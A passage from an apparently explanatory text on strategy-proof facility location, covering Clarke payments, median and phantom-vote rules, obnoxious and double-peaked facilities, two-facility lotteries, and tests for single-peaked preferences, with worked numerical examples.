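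The guarantee limits the distance to the mean, but a planner who judges rules by the worst-case ratio of total squared distance to its minimum would reach a different conclusion. With four residents at 0 and one at 2, evenly spaced phantom votes put the facility at 2, where total squared distance is 16. The minimum is 3.2, so the ratio is 5, compared with 1.25 for the median. The rule does badly here because all the residents live within a fifth of the street and the phantom votes pull the facility towards the empty part. When Caragiannis and colleagues compare the two rules on bell-shaped distributions, phantom votes do better in most cases, but the result depends largely on how widely homes are spread. A planner who expects homes to be close together but doesn't know where on the street they will be should prefer the median.

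With an even number of residents and a symmetric distribution, one phantom vote can help wherever it is. Suppose the planner uses a fixed phantom vote to break ties between the two middle homes, and the true centre of the distribution is to the right of that vote. Compared with always choosing the left middle home, this rule can only move the site to the right, and never beyond the phantom vote, so any move brings the site closer to the centre. If the centre is to the left of the phantom vote, the same argument works with the right middle home. By symmetry, both middle homes have the same average error.

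### Charging residents for harm to others

If residents can pay, the planner can build at the mean itself. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke proposed charging each person for the harm their presence does to everyone else. The planner asks for reports, builds at the site with the lowest total cost, and then works out where the facility would have gone without each resident. Each resident pays the difference in the others' total cost between the two sites.

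Suppose squared distance measures cost in money. If mᵢ is the mean home of everyone except resident i, the others' total cost at y exceeds its minimum by (n − 1)(y − mᵢ)². The planner builds at the overall mean μ, and the distance from μ to mᵢ is |xᵢ − μ|/(n − 1). The payment is therefore

(n − 1) × (xᵢ − μ)²/(n − 1)² = (xᵢ − μ)²/(n − 1).

Without the resident at 10, the mean would be 3.75. That resident's report moves the facility to 5, which lowers the other four residents' total welfare by 4 × 1.25² = 6.25, so the resident pays 6.25. Together, the five residents pay 70/4 = 17.5.

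An honest report is each resident's best choice because the payment makes residents care about everyone's costs. A resident's own cost plus payment equals the total cost to all residents, minus the lowest total cost the others could have had if that resident were absent. The resident's report can't change the amount subtracted, so each resident wants the site with the lowest total cost, and an honest report leads the planner to it. If the resident at 10 reports 15, the facility moves to 6, which lowers this resident's distance cost by 9 but raises the payment by 14.

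Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits Clarke with the proof for people who differ in a single number, such as a home address. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, proved it in general. Holmström then showed that for a wide class of utilities, including all concave quadratic ones, the planner can change each person's payment only by adding or subtracting an amount that depends solely on the others' reports.

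With linear costs and an odd number of residents, the planner builds at the median home and nobody pays. If a resident on one side of the median leaves, the median home becomes one of the two middle homes of those who remain. If the resident at the median leaves, the site lies between the two new middle homes. In both cases, all sites from one middle home to the other are best for the remaining residents as a group, and the facility is already at one of them. When the resident at 10 leaves the example street, the others' total distance is 9 at every site from 2 to 3. No one's presence harms the rest, which fits with the median rule needing no payments to keep people honest.

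### Finding out how much residents care

Payments can also reveal how strongly residents feel, which a vote can't do. Suppose costs are linear and the resident at 10 claims a cost per unit of distance three times that of the others. If the planner accepts the claim, the facility moves from 3 to 9. This raises the other four residents' total cost from 9 to 21, so the resident at 10 pays the difference, 12.

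If the claim is true, the move saves this resident 18 and is worth the payment. If it is false, the move saves only 6, and the resident does better by telling the truth. The planner therefore doesn't have to verify how tiring the walk is.

The test works only if a unit of money matters equally to everyone. A rich resident who minds the walk no more than their neighbours, but to whom a unit of money matters only a third as much, would also be willing to pay 12. The planner can't distinguish this resident from one who finds the walk harder. If the resident is rich, moving the facility to 9 raises total distance from 16 to 22 and lowers total welfare, even though the sum of costs measured in money falls.

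Clarke's argument also assumes that a resident's utility is money minus the cost of distance, so having less money doesn't change how much the walk matters. The assumption is reasonable when the payments are small compared with people's incomes, but less so when a payment would leave someone short of money for rent.

### What happens to the money

The planner can't simply divide the 17.5 equally among the residents, because each resident's report affects the total. If the resident at 10 reports 11, their cost and payment together rise by 0.20, but their fifth of the total rises by 0.54.

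If the money leaves the community, it counts as a loss. On the example street, the residents' costs and payments then add up to 87.5, which is barely better than the median's 90 and worse than the 75 that evenly spaced phantom votes achieve without payments. With squared costs, the payments always equal 1/(n − 1) of the minimum total.

That share shrinks as the population grows. *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* gives an example in which friends disagree about how many guests to invite to a party, with ideals of 20, 40 and 60. The payments waste 200 dollars in total with one friend of each kind and 140 with seven of each. More friends would bring the total down towards about 133 dollars but no further, so only the waste per person approaches zero. In a model of public goods with many participants, Hellwig (2021) finds that the surplus from payments of this type converges to zero.

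For squared costs, there is a way to return everything. The total of 17.5 is also the average, over all pairs of residents, of half the squared distance between their homes. The planner can take each pair's part of the total and divide it equally among the residents outside the pair. Resident i then receives

Σ (xⱼ − xₗ)² / (n(n − 1)(n − 2)),

where the sum runs over all pairs that do not include i. Since this refund doesn't depend on the resident's own report, honesty is still best.

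| Home | Cost with the facility at 5 | Payment | Refund | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.92 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4.33 | −3.33 |
| 9 | 16 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 25 | 6.25 | 2.58 | 3.67 |

Groves and Loeb found that payments can balance in this way when utilities are quadratic. This requires at least three residents, because with only two, nobody outside the pair can receive the money.

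Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that if people's valuations can take any form, no strategy-proof scheme can both choose the best option every time and keep all the money within the group. Nath and Sandholm (2019) build on this theorem in *Efficiency and budget balance in general quasi-linear domains*. They prove that, with at least three options, a strategy-proof scheme that keeps all the money within the group and uses neither chance nor any built-in bias between options must ignore at least one person's valuation. That person can receive what the others pay. As the number of people, n, grows, the loss per person from ignoring that valuation shrinks at least as fast as 1/n.

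The planner can choose at random which resident to ignore before anyone reports. The table compares this rule with the others under squared costs. It counts money that leaves the community as a cost, and the last column averages over streets with five homes placed uniformly at random.

| Rule | Total on the example street | Average total on random streets |
|---|---|---|
| Median, no payments | 90 | 38.1 |
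| Clarke payments, money lost | 87.5 | 41.7 |
| Evenly spaced phantom votes, no payments | 75 | 35.3 |
| One resident ignored by lot and paid the surplus | 74.4 | 35.4 |
| Clarke payments with refunds | 70 | 33.3 |

On random streets with only five residents, the lost money outweighs the gain from the better site. Ignoring one resident does about as well as using evenly spaced phantom votes, and is most useful when costs are not quadratic and full refunds may be impossible.

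Theodore Groves and John Ledyard used the quadratic case to design a scheme for other utilities. Healy and Jain (2017), in *Generalized Groves–Ledyard mechanisms*, explain that people in effect report a quadratic approximation of their preferences. The budget always balances, and the outcome is efficient in a Nash equilibrium. Unlike under Clarke's payments, though, people have to anticipate each other's reports. Healy and Jain built more general versions from a wider set of utilities that also allow balance, but found the original the most appealing because it is simple and stable.

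### Reasons not to charge

Payments also create a problem for a planner who cares about equality, because they fall most heavily on the residents who live farthest from the facility. With squared costs and no refunds, each of the five residents pays a quarter of their own distance cost, so the resident at 10, who lives farthest away, pays the most. With refunds, the resident at 10 still pays the most, and the resident at 3 receives the most.

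A majority may also object. Under the median rule, the residents at 1, 2 and 3 have costs of 4, 1 and 0. With Clarke payments and refunds, their costs plus net payments are 16.67, 7.33 and 0.67. All three are worse off, although the total for the whole street falls from 90 to 70. Residents who already know where everyone lives would vote three to two to keep the median.

Groups can manipulate the payment rule more easily than the median rule. Suppose the planner accepts any position as a report and gives no refunds, and the residents at 9 and 10 agree to report 12 and 13. The facility moves from 5 to 6.2. After their higher payments, the residents gain 3.75 and 5.25, respectively. Each one's exaggeration lowers what the other pays for exaggerating, so both gain even without paying each other, which can't happen under the median rule.

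In a large town, residents also have little reason to report their positions carefully. With squared costs, reporting a position 1 unit away from home raises the sum of a resident's distance cost and payment by 1/n, which is 0.2 with five residents and 0.001 with a thousand. Honesty is still the best choice, but a resident who finds the form tedious loses almost nothing by guessing.

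## Recognising when the method fails and what to do instead

The methods so far assume a single facility that everyone wants as near as possible. Most also assume that each further unit of distance reduces a resident's welfare by at least as much as the one before. A planner can often tell from the type of facility, or from how people travel, that one of these assumptions is false. The planner then has to search for the best site differently, and sometimes also has to change the rule for using residents' reports.

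### Costs that rise ever more slowly

The method can fail when the second kilometre bothers people less than the first. Fotakis and Tzamos (2016), in *Strategyproof Facility Location for Concave Cost Functions*, give a common reason: people walk short distances, cycle medium ones and drive long ones, so travel time grows more slowly than distance. Each person's loss of welfare is then a concave function of distance, such as its square root. Total welfare can have peaks at several homes, and a step-by-step search may stop at one that isn't the highest.

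The planner can instead calculate the total cost of putting the facility at each home and pick the lowest, because the best site is always somebody's home. As the facility moves between two neighbouring homes, it passes no other home, so each resident's distance from it changes at a steady rate. Each resident's cost is therefore concave in the facility's position on that stretch, and so is the total cost. A concave function is lowest at one end of a stretch, and here both ends are homes. Moving the facility farther out beyond the outermost homes never lowers anyone's cost.

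With square-root costs, the totals at the five homes are 8.24, 7.47, 7.51, 8.92 and 9.47, so the best site is 2. But a planner who always builds at the best reported home gives residents a reason to lie. If the resident at 3 reports 3.6, that becomes the best reported home, and the facility is built 0.6 units from the resident's real home instead of 1 unit away.

The median rule is still strategy-proof, because that property requires only single-peaked preferences. It puts the facility at 3, where total cost is only 0.5% above the minimum. If a person with the facility at home has zero cost, the median rule's total cost is never more than twice the minimum. To prove this, let m be the median and y the best site, and suppose y lies a distance D to the right of m. A concave cost c that starts at zero satisfies c(a + D) ≤ c(a) + c(D), because adding a distance D to a trip of length a costs no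 more than travelling D alone.

At least half the residents live at m or to its left, so the planner can pair each resident to the right of m with a different one from this group. Suppose the left-hand member of a pair lives a distance a from m and the right-hand member has cost e at y.

- At m, the pair's cost is at most c(a) + c(D) + e.
- At y, it is c(a + D) + e.

Neither c(a) nor c(D) is greater than c(a + D), so the pair's cost at m is at most twice its cost at y. Anyone unpaired lives at m or to its left, and is at least as well off with the facility at m as at y. Summing over everyone, the total cost at m is therefore at most twice the total cost at y. The same argument, mirrored, applies when the best site is to the left of m.

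The ratio of total cost at the median to the lowest possible total can get close to 2 when people give up after a very short distance. Suppose cost rises from 0 to 1 over the first 0.1 units and stays at 1 beyond that. Fifty residents live at 10, and another 51 live at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 5. The median is 5, where everyone except the resident at 5 has a cost of 1, for a total of 100. At 10 the total is 51, so the ratio is 1.96. It approaches 2 as both groups grow and the give-up distance shrinks.

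The limit is lower for less extreme cost functions. If cost is distance to the power q, with q between 0 and 1, the same pairing limits the ratio to 2^(1−q), which is about 1.41 when cost is the square root of distance.

Lotteries are riskier here. Fotakis and Tzamos point out that the left-right-middle rule is not strategy-proof with square-root costs.

### A facility nobody wants nearby

Residents are better off the farther they live from a waste site or a noisy factory. If each resident's utility equals their distance from the site, total welfare is the sum of these distances. The median minimises that sum, so the median rule chooses the worst place on the street. In the example, it puts the site at 3, where the distances add up to only 16.

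Distance from home is a convex function of the site's position, so total welfare is convex too. A convex function on an interval reaches its maximum at an endpoint, so one end of the street is always a best site. The planner therefore only has to compare the totals at the two ends, and the end farther from the mean home position has the higher total. On the five-resident street the mean is in the middle, so both ends give a total of 25.

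Choosing the better end from reported homes is not strategy-proof. Suppose the planner breaks ties in favour of 0. The resident at 3 can report 2, which lowers the mean to 4.8 and moves the site from 0 to 10, so that it is 7 from their home instead of 3.

A majority vote between the two ends solves this problem, since nobody gains by voting for the end they like less. The planner can also work out the votes from the reported homes, counting each resident in the left half as a vote for the right end and everyone else as a vote for the left end. In the example, 10 wins by three votes to two.

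The best possible total distance is never more than three times the total under this rule. Suppose 10 wins, so the number of residents in the left half, L, is at least the number in the right half, R. With the site at 10, everyone in the left half is at least 5 away, so the total is at least 5L. With the site at 0, those in the left half are at most 5 away and the others at most 10, so the total is at most 5L + 10R, which is at most 15L because R is at most L.

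No other strategy-proof way of choosing between the two ends has a better guarantee for an even number of residents. Suppose two residents live at 4.9 and 5.1 and prefer opposite ends, and the rule puts the site at 10. If the resident at 5.1 lived at 10 instead, the rule would still have to choose 10, because otherwise someone living at 5.1 could get the site moved to 0 by reporting 10. With homes at 4.9 and 10, the total distance is 5.1 for a site at 10 and 14.9 for a site at 0. The ratio is 2.92, and it approaches 3 as the first two homes get closer to 5.

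Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014), in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models*, prove the limit of 3 for all deterministic strategy-proof rules, using a description of every such rule. According to Chan, Lin and Wang (2025), in *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems*, each of these rules either always builds at the same place or chooses between two fixed places by checking the number of residents who prefer each place against a threshold.

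A lottery between the ends can bring the ratio down to 1.5. In the version that Chan and colleagues give, the probability of building at 0 is

(R² + 2LR) / (L² + R² + 4LR).

If three residents live at 5 and two at 10, the majority vote puts the site at 10, for a total distance of 15, while a site at 0 would give 35. The lottery chooses 0 with probability 16/37, so its expected total is 23.6. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman prove that no strategy-proof lottery can have a worst-case ratio of best total to expected total below about 1.15, which leaves a gap between this bound and the lottery's guarantee. *A Survey on Approximation Mechanism Design without Money for Facility Games* (2015) lists the known guarantees for road networks of any shape as 4 for a deterministic rule and 2 for a lottery.

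A high total distance can still leave one resident badly off. On the example street, the majority vote puts the waste site at 10, where one of the residents lives. A site at 6 would leave everyone at least 3 units away, though the total distance would fall from 25 to 19. Feigenbaum and Sethuraman show that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee any fixed share of the best possible distance for the resident nearest the site.

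The planner should also check how far the harm reaches, because the case for the ends of the street depends on every extra unit of distance helping as much as the last. If a smell carries only 3 units, a site at 6 bothers nobody. If each resident's utility is their distance from the site, capped at 3, total welfare is 15 at 6, 12 at 0 and 10 at 10. When extra distance helps less and less, total welfare is concave between neighbouring homes. The planner can then use the earlier search methods on each stretch between homes and compare the best sites found with the two ends of the street.

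Feigenbaum and Sethuraman consider facilities that divide opinion, such as a transit station that people without cars want nearby and some car owners want far away. Under their rule, each resident reports a home and a preference for near or far, and the station is built at whichever end more residents prefer. For this rule, they measure the utility of those who want the station nearby as the length of the street minus their distance from it. The ratio is again at most 3. A lottery that picks the more popular end with probability 12/23, the other end with probability 8/23 and the middle with probability 3/23 lowers it to 23/13, or about 1.77. These rules suit a town where residents disagree. If everyone lived at 5 and wanted the station nearby, the deterministic rule would still build it at one end.

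### A facility wanted near but not next door

A planner can detect this case by asking whether residents would object to a facility next door. *Facility location with double-peaked preferences* (Filos-Ratsikas, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a primary school. Parents want their children to be able to walk there but do not want the noise and parked cars outside their own house. A resident living at x then has two favourite sites, x − b and x + b. In the paper's model, a resident's disutility is c at either favourite site and rises by 1 for each unit of distance between the school and the nearer favourite.

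When cost rises in straight lines like this, the planner can find the best site by checking the residents' favourite sites and the ends of the street. Total cost is also made up of straight lines, and its slope changes only at homes and favourite sites. Each resident's cost peaks locally at their own home, so total cost never has an isolated low point there unless it is also someone else's favourite site. With b and c both equal to 1, the best site in the example is 4, where total cost is 17.

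Getting honest reports is the harder problem. The planner might always build 1 unit to the right of the median reported home, which puts the school at 4 in the example. If the resident at 9 lived at 4 instead, the school would be at that resident's home, at a cost of 2. By reporting 0, the resident could move the median from 3 to 2 and the school from 4 to 3, which would lower their cost to 1.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues solve this by tossing a coin to choose between the two favourite sites of the resident with the median home. A lie that shifts the median shifts both possible sites by the same amount in the same direction, so any gain at one is matched or outweighed by a loss at the other. The resident at 4 has a cost of 2 whether the school is at 2 or 4. If this resident reports 0, the possible sites are 1 and 3, with costs of 3 and 1, so the expected cost is still 2.

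This lottery's expected total cost is at most 1 + b/c times the minimum. Some best site lies between the two possible sites, which are 2b apart. If it is δ from the left one, building at the left site adds at most δ to anyone's cost, and building at the right site adds at most 2b − δ. The expected increase is therefore at most b per resident, and each resident's cost is at least c. On the five-resident street, the totals at 2 and 4 are 19 and 17, so the expected total is 18, about 6% above the minimum, although the guarantee allows up to 100%.

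The guarantee is useful only if residents still face a substantial burden, such as the walk to school, at their favourite sites. As c shrinks towards zero, the limit on the ratio grows towards infinity. The planner must also know b, which has to be the same in both directions.

Deterministic rules do worse, at least those that treat residents alike and shift the school by the same amount as the homes when every home shifts equally. For two residents, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues show that the only strategy-proof rules of this kind are to always build at the leftmost resident's left favourite or to always build at the rightmost resident's right favourite. In the example, the first rule puts the school at 0, where total cost is 25. With n residents, its ratio is the larger of n − 1 and 1 + 2b/c.

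If the planner can narrow the choice to two plots, a majority vote between them is strategy-proof whatever the residents' preferences. How good the outcome is depends on which two plots are on the ballot.

### Two facilities

When a town builds two libraries instead of one and each resident uses the nearer one, a resident's utility is not concave in the pair of positions, even if it is concave in the distance to the nearer library. Suppose a resident lives at 5. Libraries at 1 and 5 are ideal for this resident, and so are libraries at 5 and 9. Placing each library halfway between its positions in those two plans puts them at 3 and 7, both 2 units away, which leaves the resident worse off than under either plan.

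With two libraries, total welfare can have several local peaks. Suppose four residents live at 1, 5, 5 and 8, and each loses welfare equal to the distance to the nearer library. With libraries at 5 and 8, the total distance is 4. Moving the first library slightly to the left helps the resident at 1 but harms both residents at 5, and moving the second only harms the resident at 8. No small move reduces the total, yet libraries at 1 and 5 would reduce it to 3.

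The planner can avoid getting stuck by splitting the sorted list of homes into a left group and a right group in every possible way. For each split, one library goes at the median of each group. With n residents there are only n − 1 splits to compare:

| Left group | Right group | Total distance to each group's library |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 9, 10 | 14 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 9, 10 | 8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 9, 10 | 3 |
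| 1, 2, 3, 9 | 10 | 9 |

The third split is best, with one library at 2 and the other anywhere from 9 to 10. To minimise squared distances, the planner uses each group's mean instead of its median.

Residents can manipulate this method by misreporting where they live, which can change how the planner groups them. In the town with homes at 1, 5, 5 and 8, the resident at 8 is 3 units from the nearest library. If that resident reports 10, the best split changes, and the libraries go to 5 and 10. The resident is then 2 units from a library.

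A simple strategy-proof rule, proposed by Procaccia and Tennenholtz, places one library at the leftmost reported home and another at the rightmost. The residents at the ends have no reason to lie, and anyone else who lies can only move a library farther away from themselves. On the five-resident street, this rule gives a total distance of 4, while the minimum is 3.

The ratio for this rule is at most n − 2. In the best plan, each resident between the two ends shares a library with the leftmost or the rightmost resident. The two together walk at least the distance between their homes. So under the rule, no resident walks farther than the total distance in the best plan, and only the n − 2 residents between the ends walk. The ratio reaches n − 2 if one resident lives at 0, one at 10 and everyone else at 1. The rule then makes n − 2 residents walk 1 unit each, while with libraries at 1 and 10,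 only the resident at 0 would walk 1 unit.

*On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2012) proves that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can do better. With two facilities and five or more residents, any such rule with a bounded ratio either builds at the two outermost homes or has a dictator. With three or more facilities, no deterministic strategy-proof rule that treats residents alike has a bounded ratio.

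These worst cases may be a poor guide for a particular town. A rule that builds at the second and fourth of five reported homes is also strategy-proof, and in the example it chooses 2 and 9, which is a best plan. Its worst-case ratio has no limit, because if four residents live at 1 and one at 10, it puts both libraries at 1. A planner who knows the town has two groups of similar size may still reasonably prefer it.

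Lotteries avoid a ratio that grows with the population. In the *proportional lottery*, the planner draws one resident at random, then draws a second with probability proportional to the distance from the first, and builds at both homes. Its ratio of 4 was the best known from 2010 until August 2026, when Ma and Peng (2026) improved on it in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*. They mixed the proportional lottery with a *pair lottery*, which draws both residents together with probability proportional to the distance between them.

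The pair lottery also has a ratio of 4, but the two do badly in different towns. Ma and Peng measure how spread out a town is with a number h between 0 and 1. It is near 0 when the walks in the best plan are short compared with the distance between the two best sites. The ratio is at most 4 − h/2 for the proportional lottery and at most 3 + h for the pair lottery. Using the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives

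(2/3)(4 − h/2) + (1/3)(3 + h) = 11/3,

so h cancels out. Jia (2026), in *Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location*, found the same idea independently and calculated the best fixed mixture for a street, which has a ratio of about 3.519. That was the lowest known in 2026. Ma and Peng also prove that no strategy-proof lottery can have a ratio below about 1.207, so there may be much better ones.

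| Rule | Expected total distance in the example | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best split, if reports are honest | 3 | 1 |
| Second and fourth homes | 3 | no limit |
| Leftmost and rightmost homes | 4 | n − 2 |
| Pair lottery | 4.88 | 4 |
| Mixture of the two lotteries, 2/3 and 1/3 | 4.92 | 3.67 |
| Proportional lottery | 4.94 | 4 |

With five residents, the outermost homes have a ratio of at most 3, which is better than any of the three lotteries can guarantee. With six, only the mixture has a better guarantee than the outermost homes, and from seven on all three lotteries do. The difference becomes large in a town of thousands. The proofs that residents will report honestly under the lotteries assume that residents want to minimise their expected distance, so these proofs may fail if they want to minimise expected squared distance instead.

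For three facilities, Jia gives a lottery with a ratio of 6. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives one with a ratio of 8, which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 discovered. Both lotteries stop being strategy-proof at four facilities. Fotakis and Tzamos (2016) give a lottery that works for any number of facilities and any concave cost. It equalises the residents' expected costs, but its ratio for total cost can be as high as n.

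### Testing whether preferences are single-peaked

If the sites lie along a known line, the planner can ask a sample of residents to rank them. A ranking without ties is single-peaked exactly when no site comes below both of its neighbours on the line. Suppose there are six sites, numbered from left to right, and a resident ranks them 4, 3, 5, 1, 6, 2 from best to worst. Site 2 comes below both 1 and 3, so this ranking is not single-peaked.

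Passing the test is weak evidence of single-peaked preferences when there are few options. Escoffier, Lang and Öztürk, in *Single-peaked consistency and its complexity*, show that 2^(n−1) rankings of n options are single-peaked along a given line. For three options that is 4 of the 6 possible rankings, so a person who answered at random would pass two times out of three. For six options it is 32 of 720, or about 4%.

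Sometimes the planner has rankings but no obvious line, as with candidates for office or designs for a park. Escoffier and colleagues give a fast way to find a line along which all the rankings are single-peaked, or to show that there is none. Their method uses the fact that any option somebody ranks last must be at one end of the line. If it were between two other options, that person would prefer both of them to it, and the ranking would not be single-peaked.

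Suppose one resident ranks six park designs B, C, A, D, E, F from best to worst, and another ranks them D, C, B, E, F, A.

1. F and A each come last for somebody, so they go at opposite ends. It makes no difference which is on the left.
2. Of the remaining designs, both residents like E least. The first resident prefers A to E, so E cannot go next to A, where it would be below both of its neighbours. It goes next to F.
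3. Of B, C and D, the first resident likes D least and the second likes B least, so these two take the outer places. The first resident also prefers A to D, so D goes next to E and B next to A.
4. C takes the last place, which gives the line A, B, C, D, E, F. Both rankings are single-peaked along it.

The running time is proportional to the number of residents times the number of options. An earlier method took time proportional to the number of residents times the square of the number of options, a difference that matters when there are many options.

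If three different options each come last for somebody, no arrangement of the options on a line makes everyone's preferences single-peaked. This happens in the classic voting cycle, where three residents rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no option beats both of the others.

Sometimes no ordering of the options along a line makes even two residents' preferences single-peaked. Suppose one resident ranks four options D, C, B, A from best to worst, and the other ranks them A, C, B, D. A and D must be at the ends of the line because each is one resident's last choice. B must then be next to A for the first ranking to be single-peaked, but next to D for the second, and it can't be next to both because C is also between A and D.

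A line that fits the data may still mean little, because the rankings of a handful of residents can fit several lines. A single ranking of six options is single-peaked along 32 different lines. The planner should find the line from one sample of residents and test it on another. The method also requires every ranking to fit, so one careless answer can make it fail. In a large survey, the share of residents whose rankings fit the best line is more informative than whether everyone's do.

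Preferences can fail to be single-peaked even when the options have an obvious order. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues describe Egan's work on American surveys from 1964 to 1970 about the Vietnam War. The options were to pull out entirely, to keep troops there while trying to end the war, or to take a stronger stand. A considerable share of people ranked the middle option last. Random answers would put it last a third of the time, so the size of that share matters. Egan also found double-peaked preferences in surveys on education, health care, illegal immigration and foreign oil.

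This evidence concerns policies, where a half-measure may combine the drawbacks of both extremes. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues give the example of young professionals who prefer either high spending on public schools, which they would then use, or low spending, which would leave them money for private ones. An intermediate distance to a library does not combine drawbacks in this way, so a planner has less reason to expect the same pattern on a street.

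A few residents with unusual preferences do not give the others a reason to lie, because honesty is best under the median rule whatever anyone else reports. However, the median may no longer beat every other site in a majority vote, because its winning margin can be as small as one vote.
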